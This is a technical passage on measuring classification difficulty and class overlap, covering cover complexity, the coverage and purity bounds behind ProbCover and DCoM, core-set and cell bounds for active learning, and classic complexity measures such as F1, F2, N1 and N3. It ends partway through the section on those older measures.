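Cover complexity does not change when all distances are multiplied by the same number, but it can change under other transformations that keep their order. Squaring the distances in the table of four test points lowers cover complexity from 0.72 to 0.17, even though every test point keeps the same nearest neighbour and the nearest-neighbour rule makes the same predictions. Values are therefore comparable only if they use the same distance function.

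Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, compared eight distances on 2,000 MNIST images. The smallest distance between two images of different classes was 3.78 in raw pixels and 8.19 in the features of a network trained on 1,000 labelled images. Feature distances are also larger in general, so this difference alone does not show that the features separate the classes better. A greedy algorithm had to label 27.8% of the images with pixels and 32.6% with features before the mean distance to the nearest labelled image fell below the smallest distance between classes.

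The greedy algorithm adds the point that most reduces the mean nearest distance, which is also the point that most increases total cover. On the image datasets, greedy selection led to more accurate classifiers than random selection under all eight distances. It made little difference for two Gaussian classes with a Bayes error of 0.15, where much of the error comes from overlap that no choice of training points can remove.

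The choice of representation matters as much as the choice of distance. Jin and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 had a cover complexity of 10.2 in colour pixels, 12.1 in grey and 5.3 in the features of a trained convolutional network. For SVHN, converting to grey lowered the cover complexity from 12.7 to 10.5. A grey image is a function of the colour image, so the conversion cannot lower the Bayes error, and the drop must come from the geometry, perhaps because differences in colour no longer add to the distances.

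Distances can also follow the shape of the data. *Fermat ProbCover* (2026) replaces the Euclidean balls of ProbCover with balls based on Fermat distance, which is the smallest total over all paths through the data when each step adds its length raised to a power above 1. With a power of 2, a single step of length 1 adds 1, but ten steps of length 0.1 add 0.1 in total. Two points in the same dense cluster are therefore close even if the cluster is long and curved, while points separated by an empty gap are far apart. This could raise self cover relative to mutual cover when empty space separates the classes. But Do and colleagues show that distances that depend on density in this way can have an arbitrarily high VC dimension, which weakens the guarantee for balls chosen from the same data.

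## How well cover complexity predicts classification error

Jin and colleagues propose cover complexity as a predictor of how often a trained neural network misclassifies new inputs. They prove a theorem that bounds the error in terms of total cover, and they report an experiment in which the error of simple networks on image datasets rose roughly in proportion to cover complexity. The theorem gives the measure little support because the cover difference plays no real part in it. The experiment is stronger evidence, but only for one way of building and training networks.

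### The assumptions of the theorem

The theorem uses the earlier convention that any label that fits an input counts as correct. It also requires continuity, meaning that a label that is correct at some input must be correct at all inputs close enough to it. So a buffer zone where both classes are correct must separate the inputs where only class 1 is correct from those where only class 2 is. In an example from Jin and colleagues, inputs lie between 0 and 1. Only class 1 is correct up to 0.45, only class 2 is correct from 0.55, and both are correct in between.

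There is therefore a distance δ₀, the separation gap, such that any two inputs closer than δ₀ share a correct label. Otherwise there would be pairs of inputs ever closer together with no correct label in common. Because the inputs lie in a closed cube, some of these pairs would converge to a single point. That point has a correct label, and by continuity the same label is correct for both members of any pair close enough to it, which is a contradiction. In the example, the gap is 0.1.

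The remaining assumptions concern the training set and the network, whose outputs are probabilities for the classes.

- Each training point has exactly one correct label.
- The network gives that label a probability above c at every training point, where c is at least 0.5. A single misclassified training point violates this, and Jin and colleagues concede that it could be hard to satisfy in practice.
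- The network is smooth. Let q be the lowest probability it gives to the correct label of any training point. Its smoothness s is the largest distance such that moving an input by less than s changes every output probability by less than q − c.

Class overlap easily breaks the first condition. In the earlier example of two overlapping intervals with equal priors, both labels are correct between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third of random training points fall there. A training set of ten points has less than a 2% chance of containing none from the overlap. Discarding the ambiguous points would restore the condition, but either label in the overlap would still count as correct under the theorem. The error it bounds can therefore be zero even though the Bayes error is 1/6.

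### The proof

Let δ be the smaller of δ₀ and s, and take any input closer than δ to some training point. The two are closer than the separation gap, so the training point's label is also correct for the new input. They are also closer than s, so the network gives that label a probability above q − (q − c) = c. Since c is at least 0.5, no other class has a higher probability, and the network classifies the input correctly.

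Every input within δ of a training point is therefore classified correctly, and the accuracy is at least h(δ), the probability covered by balls of radius δ. Markov's inequality, which earlier gave a lower limit on h, completes the proof:

accuracy ≥ 1 − (√d/δ)(1 − total cover)

Since √d(1 − total cover) is N, the mean distance from a new input to the nearest training point, this is the same as

error ≤ N/δ

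Jin and colleagues checked the bound on their one-dimensional example with evenly spaced training points and a small network.

| Training points | Total cover | δ | Share of inputs within δ of a training point | Lower bound on accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.045 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.041 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 0.994 | 0.041 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
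| 80 | 0.997 | 0.038 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.0 |

With ten points, Markov's inequality alone lowers the guarantee from 0.80 to 0.38, because it must hold for the worst possible distribution of distances with the same mean.

For images, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Jin and colleagues also prove that s cannot exceed half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. Between two such points, the network has to switch from one confident answer to another, and its smoothness sets a minimum distance for that switch. The bound is therefore below 1 only if N is less than half that smallest distance. In Equilbey's sample of 2,000 MNIST images, the closest two images of different digits were 3.78 apart, and the full training set very probably contains a closer pair. With s at most 1.89 and N = 4.26, the bound on the MNIST error is at least 225%, while the networks in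 the experiment reached an error of 1%.

### The cover difference in the bound

Labels enter the bound N/δ only through δ, which depends on the closest pairs of differently labelled points. Self cover and mutual cover do not appear. To bring in cover complexity, Jin and colleagues first assume that the smoothness of a suitable network is at least a fixed fraction κ of δ_T, the smallest distance between differently labelled training points. Then they multiply and divide by the cover difference:

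error ≤ √d(1 − total cover) / min(δ₀, κδ_T) = α × cover complexity

where α = √d × cover difference / min(δ₀, κδ_T)

The cover difference in α cancels the one inside cover complexity. If the cover difference alone doubled, cover complexity would halve, α would double, and the bound would not change. Any positive number could replace the cover difference without affecting the bound. Jin and colleagues grant that the step "seems artificial" and justify it by their experiments. The theorem therefore does not connect the error to class overlap as measured by the cover difference.

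MNIST and the grey version of CIFAR-10 have nearly the same total cover (0.8480 and 0.8486) and similar mean distances to the nearest training image (4.3 and 4.8), but the best errors in the experiment were 1% and 53%. The cover difference does separate the two datasets, at 0.105 for MNIST and 0.0125 for grey CIFAR-10, but the theorem does not use it.

The rewritten bound would be informative if α were nearly the same for every dataset, as Jin and colleagues hope. The smallest distance between differently labelled points, δ_T, would then have to grow in proportion to √d times the cover difference, which is the extra distance from an input to the training points of another class. The separations Yang and colleagues measured fit this surprisingly well. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the extra distance is 4.0, 4.3 and 4.5 times the smallest separation. But these are only three datasets, and the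 theorem needs Euclidean distances, which Yang and colleagues did not use. A duplicate pair with conflicting labels, like the one they left out of SVHN, would also make δ_T zero and the bound infinite.

The evidence for a fixed κ comes from one-dimensional problems. Jin and colleagues trained networks on evenly spaced points labelled by random functions, and stopped training when smoothness began to fall. The ratio of smoothness to δ_T stayed above a positive constant as the number of points grew, but it fell as the networks became wider and especially as they became deeper. Because smoothness is too hard to compute for images, they tracked a substitute on MNIST, based on the sizes of the weight matrices and the average loss. The substitute peaked at about the time the test loss was lowest, which suggests a rule for when to stop training but does not test whether κ is constant.

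### The experiment on image datasets

Jin and colleagues measured cover complexity and error on 15 variants of six image collections. The variants included the original images, grey versions, a version of CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes merged into 20, and versions that replace the pixels with features. To get the features, they trained a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, for five passes through the data and took 1,024 numbers per image from its middle layers.

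The classifiers were fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Such a network has no information about which pixels are neighbours. For each variant, Jin and colleagues tried 12 set-ups, combining two or three hidden layers, 256 or 512 units per layer, and three learning rates. They trained each set-up for 10,000 steps with 300 images per step and kept the lowest of the 12 test errors.

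The last column of the table is the error implied by the single fitted line, error = 0.014 × √K × cover complexity, where K is the number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Cover complexity | Best error | Error on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.44 | 1% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, colour | 10 | 10.2 | 45% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, grey | 10 | 12.1 | 53% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, features | 10 | 5.3 | 18% | 23% |
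| SVHN, colour | 10 | 12.7 | 49% | 56% |
| SVHN, grey | 10 | 10.5 | 56% | 46% |
| SVHN, features | 10 | 3.0 | 23% | 13% |
| CIFAR-100, colour | 20 | 9.0 | 62% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100, grey | 20 | 11.1 | 72% | 69% |
| CIFAR-100, features | 20 | 5.3 | 40% | 33% |
| COIL-20 | 20 | 0.35 | 3% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, colour | 100 | 6.1 | 73% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100, grey | 100 | 7.4 | 81% | 103% |
| CIFAR-100, features | 100 | 4.0 | 52% | 56% |
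| COIL-100 | 100 | 0.29 | 1% | 4% |

Jin and colleagues fitted a separate line through the origin for each number of classes, K. R², the share of the variation in error that a line accounts for, was 0.89 for 10 classes, 0.99 for 20 and 0.98 for 100. The slopes rise with K (about 0.044, 0.068 and 0.116), so the same cover complexity goes with a higher error when there are more classes. Dividing the error by √K brings all 15 variants close to one line, with an R² of 0.92. Jin and colleagues do not derive the square root.

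The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it could not explain a proportional relation even if the bound were tight. Jin and colleagues therefore conjecture that the relation holds for fully connected networks that fit every training point and are smooth enough.

### How much the straight line explains

Among the seven ten-class variants, cover complexity puts 17 of the 21 pairs in the right order of error, which is better than chance. Neither total cover nor cover difference would do as well alone, because MNIST and the CIFAR-10 pixels have similar total cover, and CIFAR-10 has a smaller cover difference in features than in pixels.

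But the high R² values for 20 and 100 classes are each calculated from four points. Three of the four are versions of the same CIFAR-100 images, and the fourth is a COIL dataset near the origin. Any measure that puts COIL near zero and CIFAR-100 far from it would get a high R². COIL is also unusually easy for a distance-based measure because its training and test photographs are nearly identical.

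The single line is off by about 6 percentage points on average. It is furthest off on grey CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, where it predicts an impossible error of 103%. It also ranks the colour and grey versions of SVHN in the wrong order, because converting the images to grey lowered cover complexity but raised the error from 49% to 56%.

Jin and colleagues did not predict the error of any dataset left out of their fit. In a rough test using their table, a line fitted without the three SVHN variants predicts errors of 55%, 46% and 13% for the colour, grey and feature versions. The measured errors are 49%, 56% and 23%, so two of the three predictions are off by 10 points.

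A straight line must also fail at high cover complexity, since error cannot exceed 100%. For ten classes, the line reaches 90%, the error of random guessing, at a cover complexity of about 20. Jin and colleagues treat randomly labelled data as the hardest case. Their randomly labelled MNIST images have cover complexities of at least about 300 in absolute value, where the line would give an error of more than 1,300%.

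The random-label test shows that cover complexity separates real labels from meaningless ones, which is a weak requirement. Even this result depends on taking absolute values, because the sign of the cover difference is a matter of chance under random labels, and a labelling with a cover complexity of −300 would otherwise rank as the easiest dataset. Jin and colleagues did not run the more demanding test of replacing 10% or 20% of the labels at random. For ten classes with no overlap, this would raise the Bayes error to 9% or 18%, so the test would show whether cover complexity follows a known change in overlap.

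### Better networks on the same images

The errors in the table are high even for fully connected networks. On SVHN, all four networks with the highest learning rate were wrong 80% of the time in both pixel versions, probably because they always predicted the most common digit. The best result came from the smallest network at the lowest learning rate that Jin and colleagues tried, so an even lower rate might have done better.

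Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How far can we go without convolution*, reached an error of 30.4% on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network and no extra images, though on rescaled pixels. They lowered the error to 21.4% by adding flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training images. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, trained a very large fully connected network with two hidden layers, and then used an algorithm that removes most connections during training.

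| Dataset | Cover complexity | Error in Jin and colleagues | Neyshabur, large network | Neyshabur, few connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 6.1 | 73% | 49% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.2 | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| SVHN | 12.7 | 49% | 14% | 6% |

SVHN has the highest cover complexity of the three datasets and the lowest error in both of Neyshabur's columns. It still has the lowest error after dividing by √K, at 0.044 for the large network, compared with 0.049 and 0.079 for the other two datasets. Jin and colleagues used only 50,000 of the 73,257 SVHN training images, which may explain a little of the difference. Most of it must come from the networks and their training, so the straight line partly reflects the choice of networks and training.

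The range is wider still for a single dataset. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. A six-layer network had an error of 45.8% after 100 passes through the unaltered images, almost the same as in the table above. With shortcut connections between layers, randomly altered training images and 5,000 passes, the error was 24.6%. Training first on about 12 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet-21k collection lowered it to 5.8%.

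In defence of cover complexity, these methods change the quantity it measures, because altered copies add training points and pre-training changes the representation. Recomputing cover complexity after such changes would be a good test. This also means that a cover complexity of 10.2 is a property of certain training images in raw pixels, not of the task of recognising the ten kinds of object.

Networks that are not fully connected come much closer to the limit. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large vision network pre-trained without labels and reports that a linear classifier on its features is right on 99.6% of CIFAR-10 test images. Computing features cannot lower the Bayes error, so the Bayes error of the images is probably at most about 0.4%, apart from sampling error and the few near-duplicates between the training and test sets. At least 44 of the 45 percentage points in the first table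 would then be excess error. Repeated human labels give a separate estimate of the Bayes error.

The drop from 45% to 18% with convolutional features is also entirely a reduction in excess error. Cover complexity fell too, so it did track how hard the data were for a fully connected network to learn.

*Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning* (2022) found a similar pattern with a different measure of data complexity. In a network trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images, the complexity of the data fell along with the network's error during training, mostly in the final layers. After the first few passes, complexity kept falling for the training images but not for the test images. A measure computed in learned features can therefore look too favourable if it uses only the images that shaped those features. The counting method avoids part of this problem by using separate test points,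 but its balls are still centred on images the network was trained on.

### Later work

Jin and colleagues published their paper in *Neural Networks* in 2020. Neither they nor anyone else appears to have tested cover complexity since then on other datasets or with other kinds of network, so the evidence that it predicts classification error still comes from the 15 variants.

Later theory gives the labels a more direct role. Hwang (2024), in *Generalization bounds for regression and classification on adaptive covering input domains*, also assumes that training points cover the inputs densely, so that every input lies within a distance γ of a training point. The resulting classification bound is proportional to γ raised to the power d − 1 and to the length of the boundary between the classes, as one would expect if mistakes occur mainly near that boundary. But Hwang treats the correct class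 as a fixed function of the input, which rules out class overlap, so the bound concerns excess error only.

Other measures of difficulty have been tested more broadly. Voxel51's *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with Class-Wise Autoencoders* describes a measure based on autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. The company, evaluating its own method, reports a high correlation between this measure and the error rates of the best published classifiers on 19 image datasets, about three times as many as were used to test cover complexity. The errors of these classifiers are closer to the Bayes error than those of a small fully connected network.

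## Purity: how often neighbouring points share a label

Cover complexity uses labels only through average distances between points. A second family of covering measures records how often points within a single fixed radius share a label, whereas total cover averages over all radii. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) introduced these measures to justify ProbCover, the method described earlier for choosing which examples people should label. The measures apply to any labelled set, however its examples were chosen.

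### Coverage and purity

Coverage is the probability that a random input lies within δ of at least one labelled point, which is the earlier h(r) at r = δ.

Yehuda and colleagues assume that a function f gives every input one true label. The ball of radius δ around an input is pure if every input in it has the same label as the centre. Purity is the probability that the ball around a random input is pure, so 1 − purity is the share of data within δ of another class. Purity does not depend on which points have been labelled. As δ grows, coverage can only rise and purity can only fall.

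Together they limit the error of the nearest-neighbour rule built on the labelled points:

1-NN error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

To prove this, take an input x that the rule misclassifies. If no labelled point lies within δ of x, then x is uncovered, which happens with probability 1 − coverage. Otherwise the nearest labelled point c lies within δ of x. The rule gives x the label of c, which is wrong, so x and c belong to different classes. The ball around x therefore contains an input of another class, which happens with probability 1 − purity. Every mistake falls into one of these two cases, so the error is at most the sum of their probabilities.

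The bound holds at every radius, but a small radius leaves most inputs uncovered and a large radius makes most balls impure. For example, suppose inputs are uniform from 0 to 1, the class changes at 0.5, and the labelled points are 0.2 and 0.8.

| Radius | Coverage | Purity | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
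| 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

No radius gives a bound below 0.6, yet the true error is 0, because every input is closer to the labelled point of its own class. The bound counts all uncovered inputs and all inputs near the boundary as mistakes, although the rule classifies them correctly. More labels narrow the gap between the bound and the true error. With ten evenly spaced points, a radius of 0.05 gives full coverage and a purity of 0.9, so the bound is 0.1. With a hundred points, the bound is 0.01.

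Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, replace the fixed-radius ball with a similarity that falls gradually with distance. Their bound is 1 minus the average similarity of an input to its most similar labelled point, plus its average similarity to the most similar input of another class. If the similarity falls from 1 at distance zero towards 0 far away, this bound is a weighted average of the fixed-radius bounds, so it cannot be lower than the best of them. Its advantage is practical: on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ProbCover depended heavily on the radius, while changing the width of a bell-shaped similarity made almost no difference.

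### Random and wrong labels

Assuming that each input has one true label rules out class overlap. If inputs in some region can have either label, any ball that includes part of the region contains both classes, however small its radius. The share of impure balls therefore cannot fall below the share of data in such regions.

Purity measures how much of the data lies in the overlap, not how many errors occur there. In the earlier example of two overlapping intervals with equal priors, the impure share is 1/3 + 5δ/3 for small δ. As the radius shrinks, this share approaches 1/3, which is twice the Bayes error of 0.167. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, it still approaches 1/3, although the Bayes error is only 0.033. For two Gaussian classes, purity is 0 at every radius, whether the means are two standard deviations apart (Bayes error 0.159) or four (0.023).

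The 1-NN bound still holds if we define a pure ball as one in which only one label is possible, but it becomes very loose. For the intervals with unequal priors, the bound never falls below 0.333, while the 1-NN rule's error with unlimited labels is 0.06.

In a finite dataset, purity also depends on the number of points. A ball that contains only its centre counts as pure, so shrinking the radius far enough always brings measured purity to 1. Where two classes have posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1, a ball with ten other points is pure about 31% of the time, and one with fifty is pure less than 1% of the time. Adding data at the same radius therefore lowers the measured purity of an overlapping region.

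Wrong labels on the labelled points can raise the error without changing coverage or purity. In the example above, if an annotator gives the point at 0.8 the wrong label, the rule predicts class 1 everywhere and its error rises from 0 to 0.5. To remain valid, the bound needs an extra term for the share of data whose nearest labelled point has a wrong label, which is 0.5 here.

Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, add that hard-to-label examples tend to cluster in a network's feature space, so wrong labels can dominate whole regions. One of their remedies is to train several linear classifiers on different parts of the labelled set and distrust a label if fewer than half of them agree with it. A correct label can also fail this test if the example comes from a region where the classes really overlap.

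### Estimating purity without labels

ProbCover needs a radius before anyone has labelled the data. Yehuda and colleagues therefore estimate purity from clusters:

1. Compute features for all examples with a network trained without labels.
2. Group the features with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, with k equal to the number of classes. Treat each point's cluster as its label.
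3. At each radius, find the share of points whose ball contains only points of the same cluster.
4. Choose the largest radius at which at least 95% of the balls are pure.

Purity estimated from cluster labels cannot detect class overlap. Each location belongs to a single cluster, so the estimate approaches 1 as the radius shrinks, even if the real classes coincide. For example, if two classes follow the same normal distribution with variance 1, k-means with two clusters splits the data at the mean. At a radius of 0.063, 95% of balls are then pure by cluster label, although the true purity is 0.

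The 95% threshold also does not depend on how many labels are available. In the example with labelled points at 0.2 and 0.8, it gives a radius of 0.025, where the bound is 0.95 instead of the attainable 0.6. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Yehuda and colleagues found that smaller radii worked better as the number of labels grew. Bae and colleagues did not have the original code for choosing the radius, so they wrote their own, which one of ProbCover's authors confirmed was correct. With these radii, ProbCover was the best method they tested on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, but clearly worse than two competitors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

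Purity also depends on the representation and the distance measure. When Yehuda and colleagues measured distances between raw pixel colours instead of features, ProbCover chose much less useful examples. *Fermat ProbCover* illustrates the effect of the distance measure with 600 points in two interleaved half-circles, one per class. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.3 around a point at the tip of one half-circle reaches across the gap into the other class. A ball based on Fermat distance contains more points, but they follow the half-circle and mostly belong to the centre's class.

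### A separate radius for each labelled point

A point deep inside a class can represent a larger region than a point near the boundary. Mishal and Weinshall (2024), in *DCoM*, therefore give each labelled point its own radius. Their version of the nearest-neighbour rule divides the distance to each labelled point by that point's radius and uses the label of the point with the smallest ratio. They bound its error by

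(1 − coverage) + (1 − average purity of the balls around labelled points) + ε

where ε is the error made by estimating purity from the labelled points alone. They give no value for ε, and it could be large because the method does not pick its labelled points at random.

The rule also has an error bound without ε. If an input is covered, its smallest ratio is at most 1, so it lies inside the ball of the labelled point that the rule chooses. If that ball is pure, the rule labels the input correctly. The error is therefore at most 1 − coverage plus the probability that the rule assigns a covered input to an impure ball. In the example with labelled points at 0.2 and 0.8, two balls with radii just below 0.3 are pure and cover almost all inputs, so this bound is close to 0 instead of 0.6.

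Checking whether those balls are pure requires the labels of the points inside them, so DCoM trains a model after each round of labelling and predicts labels for the whole pool. It then gives each newly labelled point the largest radius at which a large enough share of the points in its ball are predicted to have its label. The required share rises linearly from 0.4 at zero coverage to 0.6 at full coverage.

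Mishal and Weinshall also call this share purity, but it differs from the strict purity in the 1-NN bound. A ball in which 60 of 100 points agree with the centre may pass DCoM's threshold, but Yehuda and colleagues would count it as impure. The share reflects how ambiguous the labels are. In a small ball, an average of 82% of points agree with the centre if the posteriors are 0.9 and 0.1, and 50% if the labels are coin tosses, while strict purity is 0 in both cases.

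With 1,000 labels on CIFAR-100, a network trained on examples chosen by DCoM had 20.2% accuracy, compared with 19.5% for ProbCover and 13.5% for random selection. With 11,000 labels, the accuracies were 46.9%, 44.7% and 45.7%, respectively. DCoM also uses the model's uncertainty to choose examples, so these results do not isolate the effect of separate radii.

### The core-set bound

With many labels it becomes practical to cover the whole pool and make the radius as small as possible. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, justify this approach, called core-set selection, with a bound on the average loss over the pool. The covering radius r is the largest distance from any pool point to its nearest labelled point. If the model has zero loss on the labelled points, then with high probability

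average loss on the pool ≤ r (λ₁ + λ₂LC) + a term that shrinks as the pool grows

Here C is the number of classes and L is the largest possible loss. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ limit how much the loss and the posteriors can change per unit of distance. The number of labelled points does not appear in the bound, so an extra label improves it only if it reduces the radius.

Equilbey shows that the zero-loss assumption must be stronger than it looks, because the bound can fail when classes overlap even though its formula includes posteriors. Suppose both classes have a posterior of 1/2 at every input. Someone labels one point, and training picks the constant classifier that always predicts this label. Its training loss is zero, and λ₁ and λ₂ are zero too because neither its loss nor the posteriors change with distance. For a pool of 10,000 points, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.012, but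 the classifier is wrong on about half the pool. The proof needs zero loss at the labelled points for every label that could have occurred there. When the loss is the number of mistakes, this is possible only if the labels at those points are certain.

### The cell bound

The proof by Sener and Savarese compares each pool point with a nearby labelled point and then replaces every distance by the covering radius. Equilbey leaves out that last step. The pool points that share a nearest labelled point form a cell, and the impurity is the share of pool points whose label differs from that of their nearest labelled point. For any model whose loss lies between 0 and L,

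|average loss on the pool − weighted loss on the labelled points| ≤ λ₁D + L × impurity

The weighted loss counts each labelled point in proportion to the size of its cell. D is the average distance from a pool point to the nearest labelled point with the same label.

If a pool point and its nearest labelled point have the same label, their losses differ by at most λ₁ times the distance between them. If the labels differ, the losses differ by at most L. Averaging these limits over the pool proves the bound.

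The cell bound doesn't require zero training loss or deterministic labels, so it also holds when classes overlap. But you need labels for the whole pool to compute the impurity. Impurity equals the nearest-neighbour rule's error on the pool, and it involves only one neighbour per point. In the example with labelled points at 0.2 and 0.8, the impurity is 0, but 40% of balls of radius 0.2 are impure.

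### When the radius bounds are informative

A bound on a loss that never exceeds L is informative only if it is below L. Equilbey works out when this can happen if every pool point has a certain label. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two pool points with different labels. Between these points the posterior of a class changes from 1 to 0, so λ₂ is at least 1/Δ. The core-set bound is then at least rLC/Δ, which is below L only if

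r < Δ/C

Equilbey proves another version without the factor C, which requires the radius r to be smaller than Δ. But in that case every pool point has the same class as its nearest labelled point, so the nearest-neighbour rule already classifies the whole pool correctly. A mean distance to the nearest labelled point below Δ is necessary for r < Δ, but not sufficient.

For example, suppose the pool is 100 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, with the class boundary in the middle. Δ is 0.01 and C is 2, so the core-set bound can be informative only if the radius is below 0.005, which requires labelling every point. Yet the nearest-neighbour rule makes no mistakes with two well-placed labels.

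### Equilbey's experiments

Equilbey tested the bounds on three pools: 600 points from two Gaussian classes with a Bayes error of 0.15, 1,297 small images of digits, and the 2,000 MNIST images compared earlier under eight distances. Each run started with 20 random labelled points and added between 8 and 128 more, chosen at random or by one of two greedy methods. The k-center method labels the point farthest from its nearest labelled point, to keep the radius small. The k-medoids method, the greedy algorithm described earlier, reduces the mean distance instead. Equilbey then trained a logistic regression on the labelled points and repeated each setting 50 times.

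The table shows how many labels the conditions require on the image pools. The learned features come from a network trained on 20,000 other labelled images.

| Pool | Δ | Δ/C | Smallest distance between any two points | Labels for k-center to reach r < Δ | Labels for k-medoids to reach mean distance < Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.22 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 53.9% | 6.9% |
| MNIST, pixels | 3.78 | 0.38 | 1.45 | 89.5% | 27.8% |
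| MNIST, learned features | 4.04 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 88.0% | 27.7% |

In every row, Δ/C is smaller than the distance between the two closest points of the pool, so the original condition holds only when every point has a label. The largest samples had 148 labels, or 11.4% of the digits and 7.4% of the MNIST images. Only k-medoids on the digits brought the mean distance below Δ, but the bound was still uninformative because the model's loss changed too quickly with distance.

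The cell bound was no better as a limit on the pool loss. The loss cannot exceed 1, but the bound was at least 1.40 in all 6,750 runs on the image pools. The next table lists each term of the bound for MNIST with 148 labels chosen by k-center.

| Representation | Actual difference between the two losses | Distance term λ₁D | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.32 | 3.67 | 0.30 |
| Pixels, scaled to equal length | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
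| Features learned from 100 labels | 0.20 | 3.60 | 0.29 |
| Features learned from 20,000 labels | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.17 |

The distance term makes the bound useless, but the impurity alone is usually the same size as the actual difference. The exception is the representation with pixels scaled to equal length, where the model underfits and has a high loss on both labelled and unlabelled points. Better features lower the impurity, as expected if they bring images of the same digit closer together.

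A bound could still be useful if selections with a smaller radius also had a smaller loss gap, the difference between the average losses on the pool and on the labelled points. Equilbey checked how often, in a pair of selections, the one with the smaller radius also had the smaller gap. This tended to hold on the digits at larger label budgets and to fail on the Gaussian pool and on MNIST pixels. Equilbey notes that *Density Matters* (2023), which gives each selected example its own covering radius, had already reported one case where the selection with the smaller radius had the larger gap. On the image pools, impurity nearly always ranked selections by test error better than the radius or the mean distance did.

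The k-center method reduces the radius by labelling isolated points, which leaves most of the pool farther from a label. On MNIST, its mean distance to a label was larger than with random selection, and its classifiers were less accurate when the distance measure was not derived from labelled data. With 128 added labels, k-medoids had a lower test error than random selection by 3.1 percentage points on the digits and 4.4 on MNIST pixels, but its error was 0.7 points higher on the Gaussian pool.

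On the Gaussian pool, class overlap also keeps the average impurity of unlabelled points at or above the Bayes error of 0.15, whichever points are labelled, because this impurity is a classifier's error. If the labelled points were densely spread, it would be about 0.21, the nearest-neighbour rule's error with unlimited data. Some estimates of the Bayes error use this nearest-neighbour error. Unlike strict purity, impurity depends on how ambiguous the overlap is.

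Equilbey also retrained a small neural network after each of five rounds of labelling and measured distances in its features. With these distances, the k-center method beat random selection on MNIST. The cell bound on the pool loss became informative in 195 of 750 runs on the digits, but in only 2 of 750 on MNIST. Equilbey acknowledges that larger networks and pools might behave differently. However, adding points to a pool can only reduce Δ and so make the condition on the radius harder to meet. The image experiments treat every label as certain, so the Gaussian pool is the only test with known class overlap.

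## Other measures of class overlap in a dataset

Impurity, the share of points whose nearest labelled point has a different label, is close to a much older measure. Tin Kam Ho and Mitra Basu included it among twelve measures of difficulty in *Complexity Measures of Supervised Classification Problems* (2002). They wanted to describe a classification problem, especially the shape of its class boundary, from labelled examples. In *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018), Lorena, Garcia and colleagues rescaled the measures so that a higher value always means a harder problem. The formulas below follow these rescaled versions.

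Eight points from the earlier example of two overlapping intervals illustrate the measures. The table gives each point's distance to the nearest other point of its own class and to the nearest point of the other class.

| Point | Class | Distance to own class | Distance to other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
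| 0.55 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

### Overlap of single features

Three of the measures use one feature (one coordinate of the input) at a time. F1 is 1/(1 + r), where r is the ratio of the variation between the class means to the variation within the classes, taken for the feature where this ratio is largest. For two equally common Gaussian classes with variance 1 and means Δ apart, r = Δ²/4 and the Bayes error is Φ(−√r), so F1 determines the Bayes error. It need not do so for other distributions. If one class forms a ring around the other and their means coincide, F1 is 1 although the Bayes error is zero.

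F2 uses the range of each class, from its smallest to its largest value:

F2 = product over features of (length of the overlap of the ranges / length of the combined range)

The class ranges overlap from 0.45 to 0.55, and the eight points run from 0.05 to 0.95, so F2 is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. F3 is the smallest share of points inside the overlap on any one feature.

F2 is a poor guide to the Bayes error. In the striped example with alternating classes, F2 is 0.5 but the Bayes error is zero. For two Gaussian classes four standard deviations apart, the Bayes error is 0.023, but F2 is typically about 0.24 with 1,000 points per class and 0.42 with a million, because larger samples contain more extreme values. F2 also shrinks as features are added. For example, ten features with an overlap of 0.5 each give an F2 of about 0.001.

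### Boundary points and nearest neighbours

A minimum spanning tree connects all points with links of the smallest possible total length. N1 is the share of points that this tree links to a point of another class. On a line, the tree links consecutive points, so the points at 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70 count toward N1, which is 4/8 = 0.5.

N3 is the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule when each point is classified using all the others. Only the points at 0.45 and 0.55 are closer to a point of the other class than to any other point of their own, so N3 is 2/8 = 0.25.

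N2 compares the two distance columns. If W is the mean distance to the own class and B the mean distance to the other class, then

N2 = W / (W + B)

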